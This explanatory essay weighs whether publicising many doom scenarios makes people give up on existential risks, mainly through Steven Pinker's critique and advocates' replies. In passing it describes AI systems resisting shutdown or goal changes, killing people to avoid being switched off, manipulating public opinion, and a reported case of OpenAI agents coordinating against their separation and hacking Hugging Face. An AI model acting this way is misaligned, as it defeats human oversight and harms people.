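# Does publicising many doom scenarios make people give up on existential risks?

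## The claim and the steps it depends on

Over the past 25 years, philosophers, scientists and, more recently, AI developers have published a growing number of accounts of how human civilisation could end. Critics, most prominently the psychologist Steven Pinker, think these accounts are themselves harmful because people who read enough of them will decide that humanity is finished and stop working on any of the dangers. Most of those who publish the warnings expect the opposite, because people don't work on a danger until someone has described it. Much of the disagreement is about what readers do next. For example, a woman who gives a little money to a climate group and votes partly on climate might read, within one month, that climate change, an engineered virus and AI may each end civilisation. She might then do more about any of the three dangers, do less, or carry on as before.

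### Terms

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) wrote in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* of risks that threaten "the entire future of humanity". The term also covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, even if millions of people live through it. Experts dispute whether climate change could go that far, but reading that it could may affect people even if it is untrue.

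A doom scenario is a published account of how an existential catastrophe could happen, and scenario proliferation is growth in the number of different scenarios published. Repeating the same scenario gives it more publicity but does not count as proliferation, whereas a single article can add several scenarios. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes AI-designed biological weapons, a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure, a concentration of power that brings down civilisation, and systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown. It also explains "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, and warns that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others mean the loss of human control over society.

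In this debate, fatalism is the belief that a catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does, so effort is pointless. Philosophers usually use the word for the thesis that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* entry contrasts with the everyday sense of resignation to events that seem inevitable. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, mentions another version, that human choices have no influence on future events at all, and finds it barely coherent. But the belief that human choices can't influence one particular event is coherent and sometimes true, as with the ageing of the Sun, which nobody can stop.

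A fatalist differs from someone who is merely frightened in believing that prevention would barely lower the risk. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 60% if nobody works to prevent it and 40% if many people do. She is badly frightened, but she thinks the work would help a great deal. A fatalist would put the chance close to 100% in both cases. The fatalist lacks an efficacy belief, which is the belief that an action would reduce the danger and that one is able to take it. Someone who puts the chance at 5% whatever anyone does is not a fatalist, but she also lacks an efficacy belief and will probably do nothing.

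### Two AI scenarios

The paperclip maximiser is the best known of the AI scenarios. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, adds that the system might kill people so that they could not switch it off, and might use their bodies as material. It would do this without malice. The story rests on two theses, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, and that very different final goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom nonetheless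 concluded that the overall risk seemed smallest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could then help against other existential risks.

The manipulation scenario is slower. As *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes it, AI systems write disinformation to fit each person, on a scale no one has managed before. People come to trust AI companions as friends, and whoever controls the companions passes messages through them. In the end a person's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which systems she talks to most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates manipulation of this kind, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts,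 is about a technique that could "puppeteer the emotions and thoughts of vast swathes of a country". The worry is common among specialists. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,345 AI researchers rated eleven scenarios, and 79% thought the manipulation of large-scale public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, against 73% for dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses. (The answers do not reveal whether the researchers thought manipulation especially likely or especially bad.)

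Nobody has to die in the second story, so it may not count as an existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event, which seems to exclude it. Kasirzadeh argues for a second route to catastrophe, in which smaller harms such as manipulation wear down institutions and trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. If she is right, there are considerably more candidate scenarios, because many familiar complaints about AI describe harms that could lead to a catastrophe.

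### Four steps

The critics' claim is a chain:

1. Writers publish more doom scenarios.
2. People who come across them judge catastrophe more likely.
3. They conclude that nothing can be done.
4. They act less, and cooperate less with others, against AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and the rest.

Hardly anyone disputes that step 1 is happening. People disagree about whether each later step follows from the one before it, and the argument fails if any of them doesn't.

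Reading about more scenarios need not raise anyone's estimate of the risk. If a reader put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 5%, that 5% may already include the paperclip story and the manipulation story. Learning about them would then show her more of how a catastrophe could happen without changing her estimate. She may also find a scenario silly and take the whole subject less seriously. Or she may dismiss published estimates because they vary so widely. Axios reported 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. Hinton also said that anyone giving such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

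Even if her estimate does rise, she need not conclude that nothing can be done. A householder who thought the river flooded one year in a thousand gains a reason to buy sandbags when he learns that it floods one year in ten. A believable remedy breaks the link between a higher estimate and giving up, so the effect of a warning depends a good deal on whether it comes with one. People sometimes respond to a danger they cannot affect by trying to find out more about it. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, recalls that after Newton's *Principia* scientists worried that the solar system was unstable. Their work on the problem drove advances in mathematics and physical astronomy, and it showed that the planets' orbits were more stable than people had feared. The example is encouraging, but it concerns a small number of very able mathematicians and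 is weak evidence of how newspaper readers would respond.

A person can also become a fatalist without raising her estimate of the danger. She might have thought catastrophe very likely for years and lost hope only when she learned that the people in charge had no plan. In that case, the number of scenarios would not have caused her fatalism.

The claim also depends on hopelessness leading to inaction. According to an old argument, calling a doctor is pointless if you are fated to recover from an illness. The standard reply is that you may be fated to recover because you call one. In practice, belief in fate has accompanied a lot of activity, and Schliesser cites Adam Smith's remark that Stoicism tended to move its followers to heroic and benevolent action. People who have lost hope may also keep up a standing donation out of habit, or go to a meeting because their friends will be there.

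The claim about climate change and nuclear weapons also requires despair about one danger to spread to others. This could happen most directly if people expected the first danger to kill everyone before efforts against the others paid off. A woman who is certain that AI will kill everyone by 2030 has little reason to care about the temperature in 2100. But the effect shrinks quickly as certainty falls. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead within ten years, a climate measure that pays off in 2060 loses about a tenth of its expected value to her, which would change her mind only if she were already close to indifferent. She may not reason like this, and it would take experiments to find out whether people do.

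None of the steps has to hold for everybody. In an invented example, 400 of a thousand readers raise their estimate of the danger, 100 of those conclude that nothing can be done, and 50 of those do less as a result. Critics would be right that the warnings had made some people give up. But if 60 of the other readers who raised their estimate started to do more, by about as much each, the warnings would still have raised the total effort. So finding some fatalists or some new activists in a survey does not show whether warnings raise or lower the total effort.

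### Effects that look like fatalism

If the reader cancels her donation to the climate group after her month of alarming news, fatalism is one of several possible explanations.

A donor who stops giving to climate work may have moved her money to a group that works on AI. Psychologists who study this possibility have a hypothesis called the "finite pool of worry", that more worry about one danger leaves less for the others. Climate work loses her support, but she has not given up, and her total effort may be unchanged. Schliesser's impression is that the people who fear climate catastrophe and the people who fear AI are two almost completely distinct groups. If so, the number of donors who could switch may be small, though he has not counted anyone.

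She may instead have stopped believing warnings in general. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Someone who has seen a few predictions like that fail may decide that the danger is small. This is nearly the opposite of fatalism, since a fatalist believes the warnings completely.

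A person overreacts when a warning leads her to do too much, or to do something harmful, such as backing a measure more drastic than the danger justifies. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about which measures are overreactions. Whether or not she has overreacted, she has become more active rather than given up.

Researchers could separate most of these cases by asking how likely she thinks the catastrophe is and whether she thinks anything could make it less likely. If they record only her donations, or only how worried she feels, they cannot tell fatalism from the other cases. The distinction matters in practice because a believable plan of action might persuade a fatalist to start helping again, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the whole alarm is false.

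### September 2026

This argument was fairly specialised until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026), though one person can account for many views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

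Critics called it hype meant to raise the companies' valuations. That charge fits Coxon poorly, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months and said in an interview, reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he left before any of his shares vested. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger's figure was his own, not an official Anthropic estimate. Hubinger also described the risk from existing models as low.

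The episode is an awkward example of scenario proliferation. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, wonders why these posts had such an impact when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had given the same warning in 2014. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone. He gave the public a number, backed by the authority of his job, and journalists then supplied the scenarios. If people did lose heart that month, it would be hard to attribute that to the number of scenarios publicised.

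People may have understood the 10% figure in different ways. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggested that inside an AI lab it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas most people hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. Someone who hears it as most people do will probably raise their estimate of the danger by more than Hubinger intended.

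The messages were mixed on whether anything could be done. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic, for all its efforts, still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which is very discouraging coming from someone in his position. Coxon was more practical. He wanted coordination between the companies and raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities. But the line that spread was the one about extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, and many people who saw it may never have come across the proposal.

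## The case that publicising doom scenarios does harm

Pinker made this argument eight years before Coxon's post, in a chapter of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which he adapted into an essay for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. In the essay, he grants that publicity looks harmless at first, because if a danger turns out to be imaginary, the world has only taken precautions it didn't need. He then gives three reasons to expect worse: a false alarm can itself lead to catastrophe, far-fetched dangers draw attention away from real ones, and people who hear too much about doom stop trying.

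### False alarms

In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. Pinker blames the fear of it for the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. He also cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. President Bush argued that the final proof might come as a mushroom cloud. Most nuclear powers still won't rule out using nuclear weapons first, and Pinker thinks this is partly because they want the option of using them against bioterrorism and cyberattacks. If he is right, fear of those threats is increasing the danger from nuclear weapons.

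These cases show that a false alarm can do great harm. They are weaker evidence about doom scenarios, since each concerned one enemy's weapons, and few people thought that Saddam could end civilisation. The Iraq war and the AI debate share a way of reasoning, in which a large enough possible loss makes a drastic measure look sensible even when the evidence for the danger is thin. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% could justify almost anything that way. But nobody in these examples gave up. The harm came from governments believing the alarm and acting on it vigorously.

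The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint about AI in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. His "doomers" are people who warn that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) is both dangerous and close. They wanted to slow AI down, but Marcus thinks their warnings sped it up by giving AI companies free publicity and encouraging the White House to see the technology as critical to the nation's survival. He suggests this explains, "perhaps in part", why Pete Hegseth, who runs the American military, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Marcus's caution is reasonable, because officials could see for themselves what the products did, and the companies were promoting them anyway.

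### Dilution

Pinker's second argument is that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". He regards climate change and nuclear war as unmistakable threats that will take immense effort to reduce, and argues that listing them alongside exotic scenarios of tiny or unknown probability makes them seem less urgent. He says people judge probabilities badly and instead play out scenarios in their minds. If two dangers are equally easy to imagine, people may therefore think them equally likely and worry no more about the real hazard than about the science-fiction plot.

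The items in Pinker's budget are limited in different ways. A donor can't give the same pound to two charities, and a physicist can't spend the same year on both killer robots and solar cells. But new causes can bring in new money. The philanthropists who funded institutes to study existential risk made their fortunes in technology, and they might not have funded carbon storage instead. Psychologists would have to study whether anxiety runs out as money and time do.

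The argument also depends on a reliable list of the genuine dangers, and the critics don't agree on one. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, tells Mounk that biological warfare and possibly nuclear war are real existential risks, but he puts extinction by AI in the same class as aliens landing tomorrow. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* treats war as the only threat for which doomerism might be a rational response, and counts climate change and AI as serious problems that don't warrant it. Pinker's 2018 list of overblown menaces included teenagers who brew a genocidal virus. If engineered viruses are as dangerous as Kaplan thinks, publicising them would direct effort to the right place, and Pinker's list would have weakened that effort by calling the threat overblown.

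### Giving up

Pinker calls the last harm "the greatest danger of all". He fears that reasonable people will look at the grim facts and conclude, in a line he borrows from a 2016 article in *The New York Times*, that "humanity is screwed". They would then see no reason to forgo the convenience of fossil fuels or press governments to rethink their nuclear weapons. He cites a 2013 survey in which pessimists tended to favour looking after their own, and polls in which 15% of people worldwide, and between a quarter and a third of Americans, expected the world to end before they got much older. The polls don't show where people got this idea, and some of the Americans may have been expecting the Second Coming rather than a technological disaster.

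The word "screwed" covers both a high chance of catastrophe and the belief that nothing will help, and Pinker gives little argument for why people would go from the first to the second. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* (2026), a Romanian summary of a *New York Times* essay, contains a possible explanation. Someone who wants to prevent a disaster draws a rising trend line and warns that it may be humanity's fate, but her listeners take it as a prediction of what will happen.

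Pinker's remedy is to talk about solutions. He says that climate change and nuclear war are unsolved, but that this does not make them unsolvable. He lists carbon pricing, zero-carbon energy and stronger international institutions, and points out that the world has already cut its nuclear arsenals by 85% and its carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of GDP by 44%. A frightening account of climate change that ended with a workable plan would therefore be close to what he recommends.

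He also says that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real, which concedes more than he needs to. If a danger is real and effort would reduce it, a message that makes people give up does more harm than it would if the danger were imaginary, because their effort would have done some good. The other two arguments do depend on the scenarios being far-fetched. A true warning about a missile gap would not have been a false alarm, and adding a serious danger to a list of serious dangers is not obviously a mistake.

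Each of the harms can therefore occur without the others. A false alarm might start a war among people who are energetic and purposeful, a donor might switch causes without losing heart, and a whole country might despair over a single real danger, though only this last case is fatalism. Pinker does connect the number of scenarios with despair at one point, writing that people who can imagine more ways for bad things to happen will think it more likely that something bad will happen. Psychologists have tested that claim directly.

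Pinker adds that few writers on technological risk think much about the psychological effects of what they publish. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written at length about existential risk, disputed this in *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's* chapter on existential threats. Torres's own book stresses how much value the future could hold, as a reason for hope, and endorses what the economist Paul Romer calls "conditional optimism", roughly the view that things can go well if people work at it. Torres also accused Pinker of taking at least two quotations completely out of context. Pinker responded in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True, that he had used the "screwed" line to introduce fatalism and its dangers. That is a fair defence of the quotation, but it means that the line illustrates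 the worry and is not evidence that anyone has stopped working on existential risks.

### Why there are so many scenarios

Pinker thinks that very little limits the number of doom scenarios, because nobody can check how likely they are. An engineer can check an estimate of how often bridges fail against thousands of bridges, but nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the catastrophes. When someone says that civilisation has a 0.01 or a 0.0001 chance of ending, the figure is, in Pinker's words, "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence".

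Pinker doesn't think records of past disasters solve the problem. The sizes of wars and of cyberattacks roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of an event larger than x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ for some positive number a. Enormous events are rare under such a law, though not astronomically rare. To estimate the chance of a war far deadlier than any on record, researchers have to extend the curve beyond the data, and the answer depends heavily on a. For example, multiplying the death toll by 10,000 makes a war at least that deadly 100 times less likely if a is 0.5, but about 600 times less likely if a is 0.7. (The numbers are invented.) Pinker says the few, scattered data points at the far end tend to stray from the smooth curve, so researchers can't use them to tell which estimate is right.

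He expects estimates that nobody can check to drift upwards. People judge an event likely if they can easily think of examples (the availability bias), and they give bad possibilities more weight than good ones (the negativity bias). He also sees a market for gravitas, as he calls it, among commentators, in which those who predict something dreadful seem serious and responsible, while measured people seem complacent.

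Pinker was harsher about AI scenarios in a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He placed them in "the theater of the imagination" and complained that they start from a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. The arithmetic partly supports him. A story that needs five independent assumptions, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of being true, even though every step sounds plausible. But the total danger depends on all the possible stories together, including those nobody has written.

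Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, an American research organisation, has a similar objection. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He and his colleagues had examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate as possible routes. They found that anyone trying to cause extinction would have to overcome significant constraints, but they did not rule it out. Nobody can show that these probabilities are tiny if they are impossible to estimate. Pinker's phrase "minuscule or unknown" covers two different situations, and an unknown probability may deserve a good deal of attention.

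The history of such predictions gives some support to the idea that they have social causes. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) traces predictions of doom from nuclear war through overpopulation and global warming to AI, but finds no similar popular fear during the Industrial Revolution of the 1770s. Even in the age of trains and electric light, the only such fear was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. Fast technological change alone therefore does not seem to make people expect the end of the world. The failure of all past predictions of human extinction is less comforting, because nobody would be here to notice if one had come true.

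### The Y2K bug

Pinker's longest example is the Y2K bug. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, and in the 1990s computer scientists warned that many programs would read 2000 as 1900 and malfunction. People predicted that planes would fall from the sky and nuclear missiles would launch themselves. The world spent about $100 billion on reprogramming. Pinker was in New Zealand, where the new year came early, and phoned his family at home to say that nothing had happened.

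The usual reply is that nothing happened because programmers had fixed the software. Pinker compares them to a man who sells elephant repellent and takes credit for the absence of elephants. He says many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either. Comparing them with those that did prepare is the right test, because if the repairs had prevented a disaster, places without repairs should have suffered one. But those places may have had less old software, or may have used programs that the manufacturers had already corrected, and Pinker gives no figures. He accepts that some software needed updating, including a program on his own laptop that displayed the year as 19100. The repairs may well have prevented many expensive faults without preventing a disaster.

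Y2K doesn't support the claim that publicising doom scenarios makes people give up. For years, people heard that the machines they depended on might all fail on the same night, and they responded with an enormous repair programme. If most of the money spent on it was wasted, Y2K was a false alarm, like the missile gap.

### Pinker in autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks AI could well wipe out humanity, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He still held that most of the scenarios are "preposterous", including the paperclip maximiser.

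In 2018, Pinker gave two reasons. The first was that people confuse intelligence with a will to dominate, which evolution gave humans but designers need not build into a machine. The second was that stories like the paperclip one make everyone in them both brilliant and idiotic. The humans can build an all-powerful AI but give it control of the world without testing it, and the AI can transmute elements but misunderstands a simple request. The letter adds another argument, which Alexander quotes and rejects in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise to omniscience. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

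According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable large language models (the systems behind chatbots) would become and how recklessly companies would release them. The risks he now takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints. In 2018 he had made fun of the idea that teenagers might brew a virus or take down the internet from their bedrooms. These positions are consistent, since he can take an attack seriously without thinking that it would end civilisation. Still, a reader who took her priorities from the 2018 essay might have neglected the risks he now stresses.

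The letter's subtitle, "doomerism may be counterproductive", is cautious about whether the warnings backfire. By IT之家's account of the argument, painting scenes of doomsday does not help against bioterrorism or unconstrained agents, whereas careful safety engineering does, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. This is a weaker claim than the one about "the greatest danger of all", because a warning can fail to help without making anybody give up. Pinker also finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release AI products came from the group that had long warned about the risks. Like Marcus's complaint, this one is about people who do too much rather than give up.

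Two months later, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a much longer essay on "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". It opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty, and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories. It then kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, which he says makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Pinker also discussed where such precise-sounding odds come from in an interview with Michael Shermer (2026) four days later, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*.

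*AI 2027* is a good example of what Pinker complained about in 2018. The drones and factories make the story easy to picture, but each extra detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. Its authors can reply that they are confident of the general danger, not the details. Pinker distinguishes safety from doom, so he can support practical work on AI while objecting to talk of extinction. This is a real change of emphasis from 2018, when he compared the threat of annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug and said little about other dangers from AI.

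### Forecasts as a form of power

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and author of *Prophecy*, a book about prediction, worries about what forecasters gain from frightened people. When The Irish Times asked her whether forecasts of AI doom do more harm than good, she replied that paying them so much attention, and panicking over them, increases the risk. Frightened people can become paralysed, as Pinker fears, or willing to hand power to people who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. Those who hand over power have lost confidence in their own ability to prevent the catastrophe, but they aren't fatalists, because they still believe that somebody can prevent it.

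Véliz distrusts the forecasts partly because they differ so much. Nine expert forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In another study, 89 people, including "superforecasters" with unusually good prediction records, put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38%. The first figure is about 80 times the second, and the difference between the questions can hardly explain all of that. Véliz suspects that the lower figure is closer to the truth. She also concludes that forecasters are "clueless", and that we can therefore learn little about the world from their predictions.

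But a prediction that contains little information can still influence the people who hear it. "Prophets impose their view of the future on you," Véliz writes. An AI executive who announces that an enormously powerful and dangerous technology is coming also suggests whom the public will have to rely on. Véliz warns against companies that sell risk management while adding to the risk. Her argument is plausible, but she doesn't measure how often this happens. The argument also applies much better to a chief executive than to Coxon, who had given up his job.

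The same *Irish Times* article gives a small example of how a forecast can change as it spreads. Hubinger's forecast was for the next decade, but the columnist jokes that there is no point in paying into a pension if there is a more than 10% chance that everyone will be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030.

### The story that AI is inevitable

In *Down with AI doom* (2026), Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, writes about hopelessness over the spread of AI through workplaces and phones, rather than over extinction. She objects to technological determinism, the idea that technology simply arrives and society adapts, because it makes change "seem inevitable when it is actually a choice". In a survey for a report by her institute, 70% of respondents felt it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI.

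Devlin finds that feeling powerless about AI is making people resentful rather than passive. She points to copyright lawsuits, marches against data centres, and the tens of thousands of people who have written to their MPs about access to private data. The protesters may not be the people who feel most powerless. But someone can consistently believe that they can't avoid AI by themselves and that a large enough group could change how companies use it.

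Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* extends the complaint about inevitability to warnings of extinction. It argues that alarmists inside the industry want the public to ask only how to build this technology, not whether anyone should, and cites as evidence that nearly all of them keep building it. Coxon, who resigned and suggested a temporary ban, doesn't fit this theory well. Ball argues more broadly that the industry has set the terms of the whole debate by presenting technical progress as something like a law of nature. He thinks the industry's enthusiasts and its prophets of doom differ less than one might suppose, since both proclaim that the technology is awesomely powerful.

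People who believe both that AI is inevitable and that it would kill everyone have very little left to try. Those who hold only the first belief can try to make AI safe, and those who hold only the second can try to stop it. Even the title of Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves open the possibility that nobody builds it. Doom scenarios supply only the belief that AI would be fatal, so companies that describe their products as unstoppable may be responsible for some of the fatalism that Pinker blames on the people who warn about AI.

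## The case for publicising them, and how advocates answer the charge

People who warn about existential risks answer Pinker's charge with four arguments: the public is entitled to the truth, warnings have prevented disasters before, researchers who study these dangers have thought about despair, and discipline can keep scenarios from multiplying without limit. Someone can accept any one of these without the others. For instance, they might want AI companies to disclose every danger they know of even if each disclosure made the public gloomier.

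### Telling the truth

An engineer who finds that a dam may burst should tell the people living below it, and few of them would thank her for keeping quiet to spare their feelings. They may want to move, or to press the owner for repairs, and they can do neither if they don't know. Advocates think the same applies to AI. In September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had warned of "existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for its planned sale of shares. A prospectus lets investors decide whether to accept a risk to their money. People who will never own a share would bear the risk to their lives, so they seem to have at least as good a claim to hear about it. (Lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning reveals little about how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.)

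In *Climate catastrophe*, a defence of studying the worst that climate change could do, Davidson and Kemp argue that democracies need open and honest assessments of risk, and that concerns about messaging shouldn't get in the way. Openness also has a practical advantage, because people would have little reason to believe an expert's good news if she admitted to hiding bad news to keep them cheerful.

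Torres, in the second part of the critique of Pinker's chapter, thinks emotions matter most when a danger is real, because somebody then has to persuade people to work and vote against it. Torres therefore rejects Pinker's remark that emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real, even though it seems to give advocates an answer to the charge.

Torres seems right about this, and it limits what an appeal to truth can achieve. Honesty rules out hiding a danger, but it doesn't settle how often to repeat the warning or how much space to give the remedy. A doctor has to tell her patient that he has cancer, but she doesn't have to remind him every morning, and she would mislead him if she left out that it was treatable.

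Honesty also justifies some very discouraging statements. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence may have made some readers lose hope, but it would be strange to ask him to sound more confident than he was. The argument from honesty is weaker for scenarios whose probability nobody knows. The writer of such a scenario can report only a possibility, and an honest account would include the doubts about it. The argument is also about what people owe each other, so it can't show that Pinker is wrong about how readers respond.

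### Warnings that worked

In a 1960 paper in *Science*, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They fitted past figures to a curve on which each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Exponential growth is slower, because the population doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. On a curve like von Foerster's, if one doubling took 40 years, for example, the next would take 20 and the one after that 10. All the doublings, however many, would fit within 80 years, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

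Researchers held a conference in Vienna on the end of the world to mark 13 November, the date von Foerster had chosen for doomsday. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), they discussed whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it or make matters worse. Von Foerster wasn't entirely serious, and chose the date partly because it was his birthday, but the article credits him with an eye-catching warning about population growth.

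It's hard to tell whether the warning did any good. Birth rates fell in many countries for reasons that had little to do with a paper in *Science*, such as contraception and the schooling of girls. Fear of overpopulation also helped persuade the Indian government to sterilise millions of people in the 1970s, many of them under duress. The episode looks more like one of Pinker's false alarms than a success for those who favour publicising doom scenarios.

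Ozone depletion and acid rain are much better examples of effective warnings. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the Sun's ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut the gases two years later. With acid rain, people could see dead lakes and damaged forests, and power companies could reduce the sulphur in their smoke. Hindustan Times concludes that a warning can prompt useful action if it shows credible consequences and a way to prevent them.

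AI meets these conditions only in part. There is some visible evidence. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, learned to coordinate in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That was alarming but far short of extinction, whereas the ozone hole was the very damage chemists had feared. The remedy is also more doubtful. Manufacturers could replace the gas in spray cans fairly cheaply. Alexander, according to IT之家, wants better AI safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down, which would cost much more, and nobody knows whether it would be enough.

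The examples also come from people who believe in warnings and remembered the ones that succeeded. A fair test would also count the warnings that nobody heeded. The public heard about ozone depletion as one danger with one cause, so the success of that warning is evidence that a warning can work, but it is little guide to how people react to twenty.

Advocates also struggle to point to successes, because a disaster that people prevent looks much like one that was never going to happen. The conference discussed the models that led governments to impose lockdowns during the pandemic, and those lockdowns may have helped keep the models' worst predictions from coming true. Torres makes a similar point about Y2K. Pinker's source for that example was a short *New York Times* article about a documentary, and Torres complains that Pinker left out its less convenient findings. The documentary makers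 thought much of the alarm was overblown but some of the concerns were legitimate, and they concluded that lessons from the repairs helped the financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

This defence is reasonable for Y2K, but anyone whose prediction fails can use it. The ozone example is more convincing because scientists could measure the gases and the hole, and didn't have to rely on the absence of a disaster as evidence.

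### What the field has written about despair

Pinker was unfair to several people when he complained that few writers on technological risk consider the psychological effects of their work. Torres cites Bostrom, who suggested in one of the field's founding papers that scholars might have neglected the subject because it was so depressing. Bostrom added that the point was not "to wallow in gloom and doom" but to find ways of improving humanity's chances. Toby Ord, the physicist Max Tegmark and others have written about "existential hope", the prospect that the future could turn out extremely well. Torres also warned readers about what the environmental scientist Jennifer Jacquet calls the "anthropocebo effect", a pessimism that leads people to accept human destruction as inevitable and so makes the damage worse.

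These writers had noticed the problem, and Jacquet's term describes something close to Pinker's fatalism. Bostrom's suggestion supports Pinker a little, since it implies that gloom can discourage people who might help. But a careful passage in an academic book does little for people who learn about the subject from a post or a headline. Coxon wanted the companies to coordinate, but most people saw the claim that AI could kill everyone.

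Torres also asked what evidence Pinker had that gloom does harm. Pinker had drawn on the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who thinks that "collapse anxiety", the fear that civilisation may fall apart and nobody can stop it, is a major reason Americans aren't happier. Torres found no data to support this. Pinker had also quoted a claim that a quarter of Australian children were so troubled that they expected the world to end before they got older. Torres traced the figure to a report that also found that 44% of children worried about the future impact of climate change. Torres took this as an encouraging sign that they were paying attention to a real danger.

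The figures give little support to either reading, because they record what the children felt and not what they did. Torres has better evidence from personal experience, having begun to study existential risk because humanity had so much to lose. Fear can clearly motivate some people. But people who make a career of studying catastrophe are the ones it motivated, and someone who lost heart after reading the same books would be unlikely to write a critique of Pinker.

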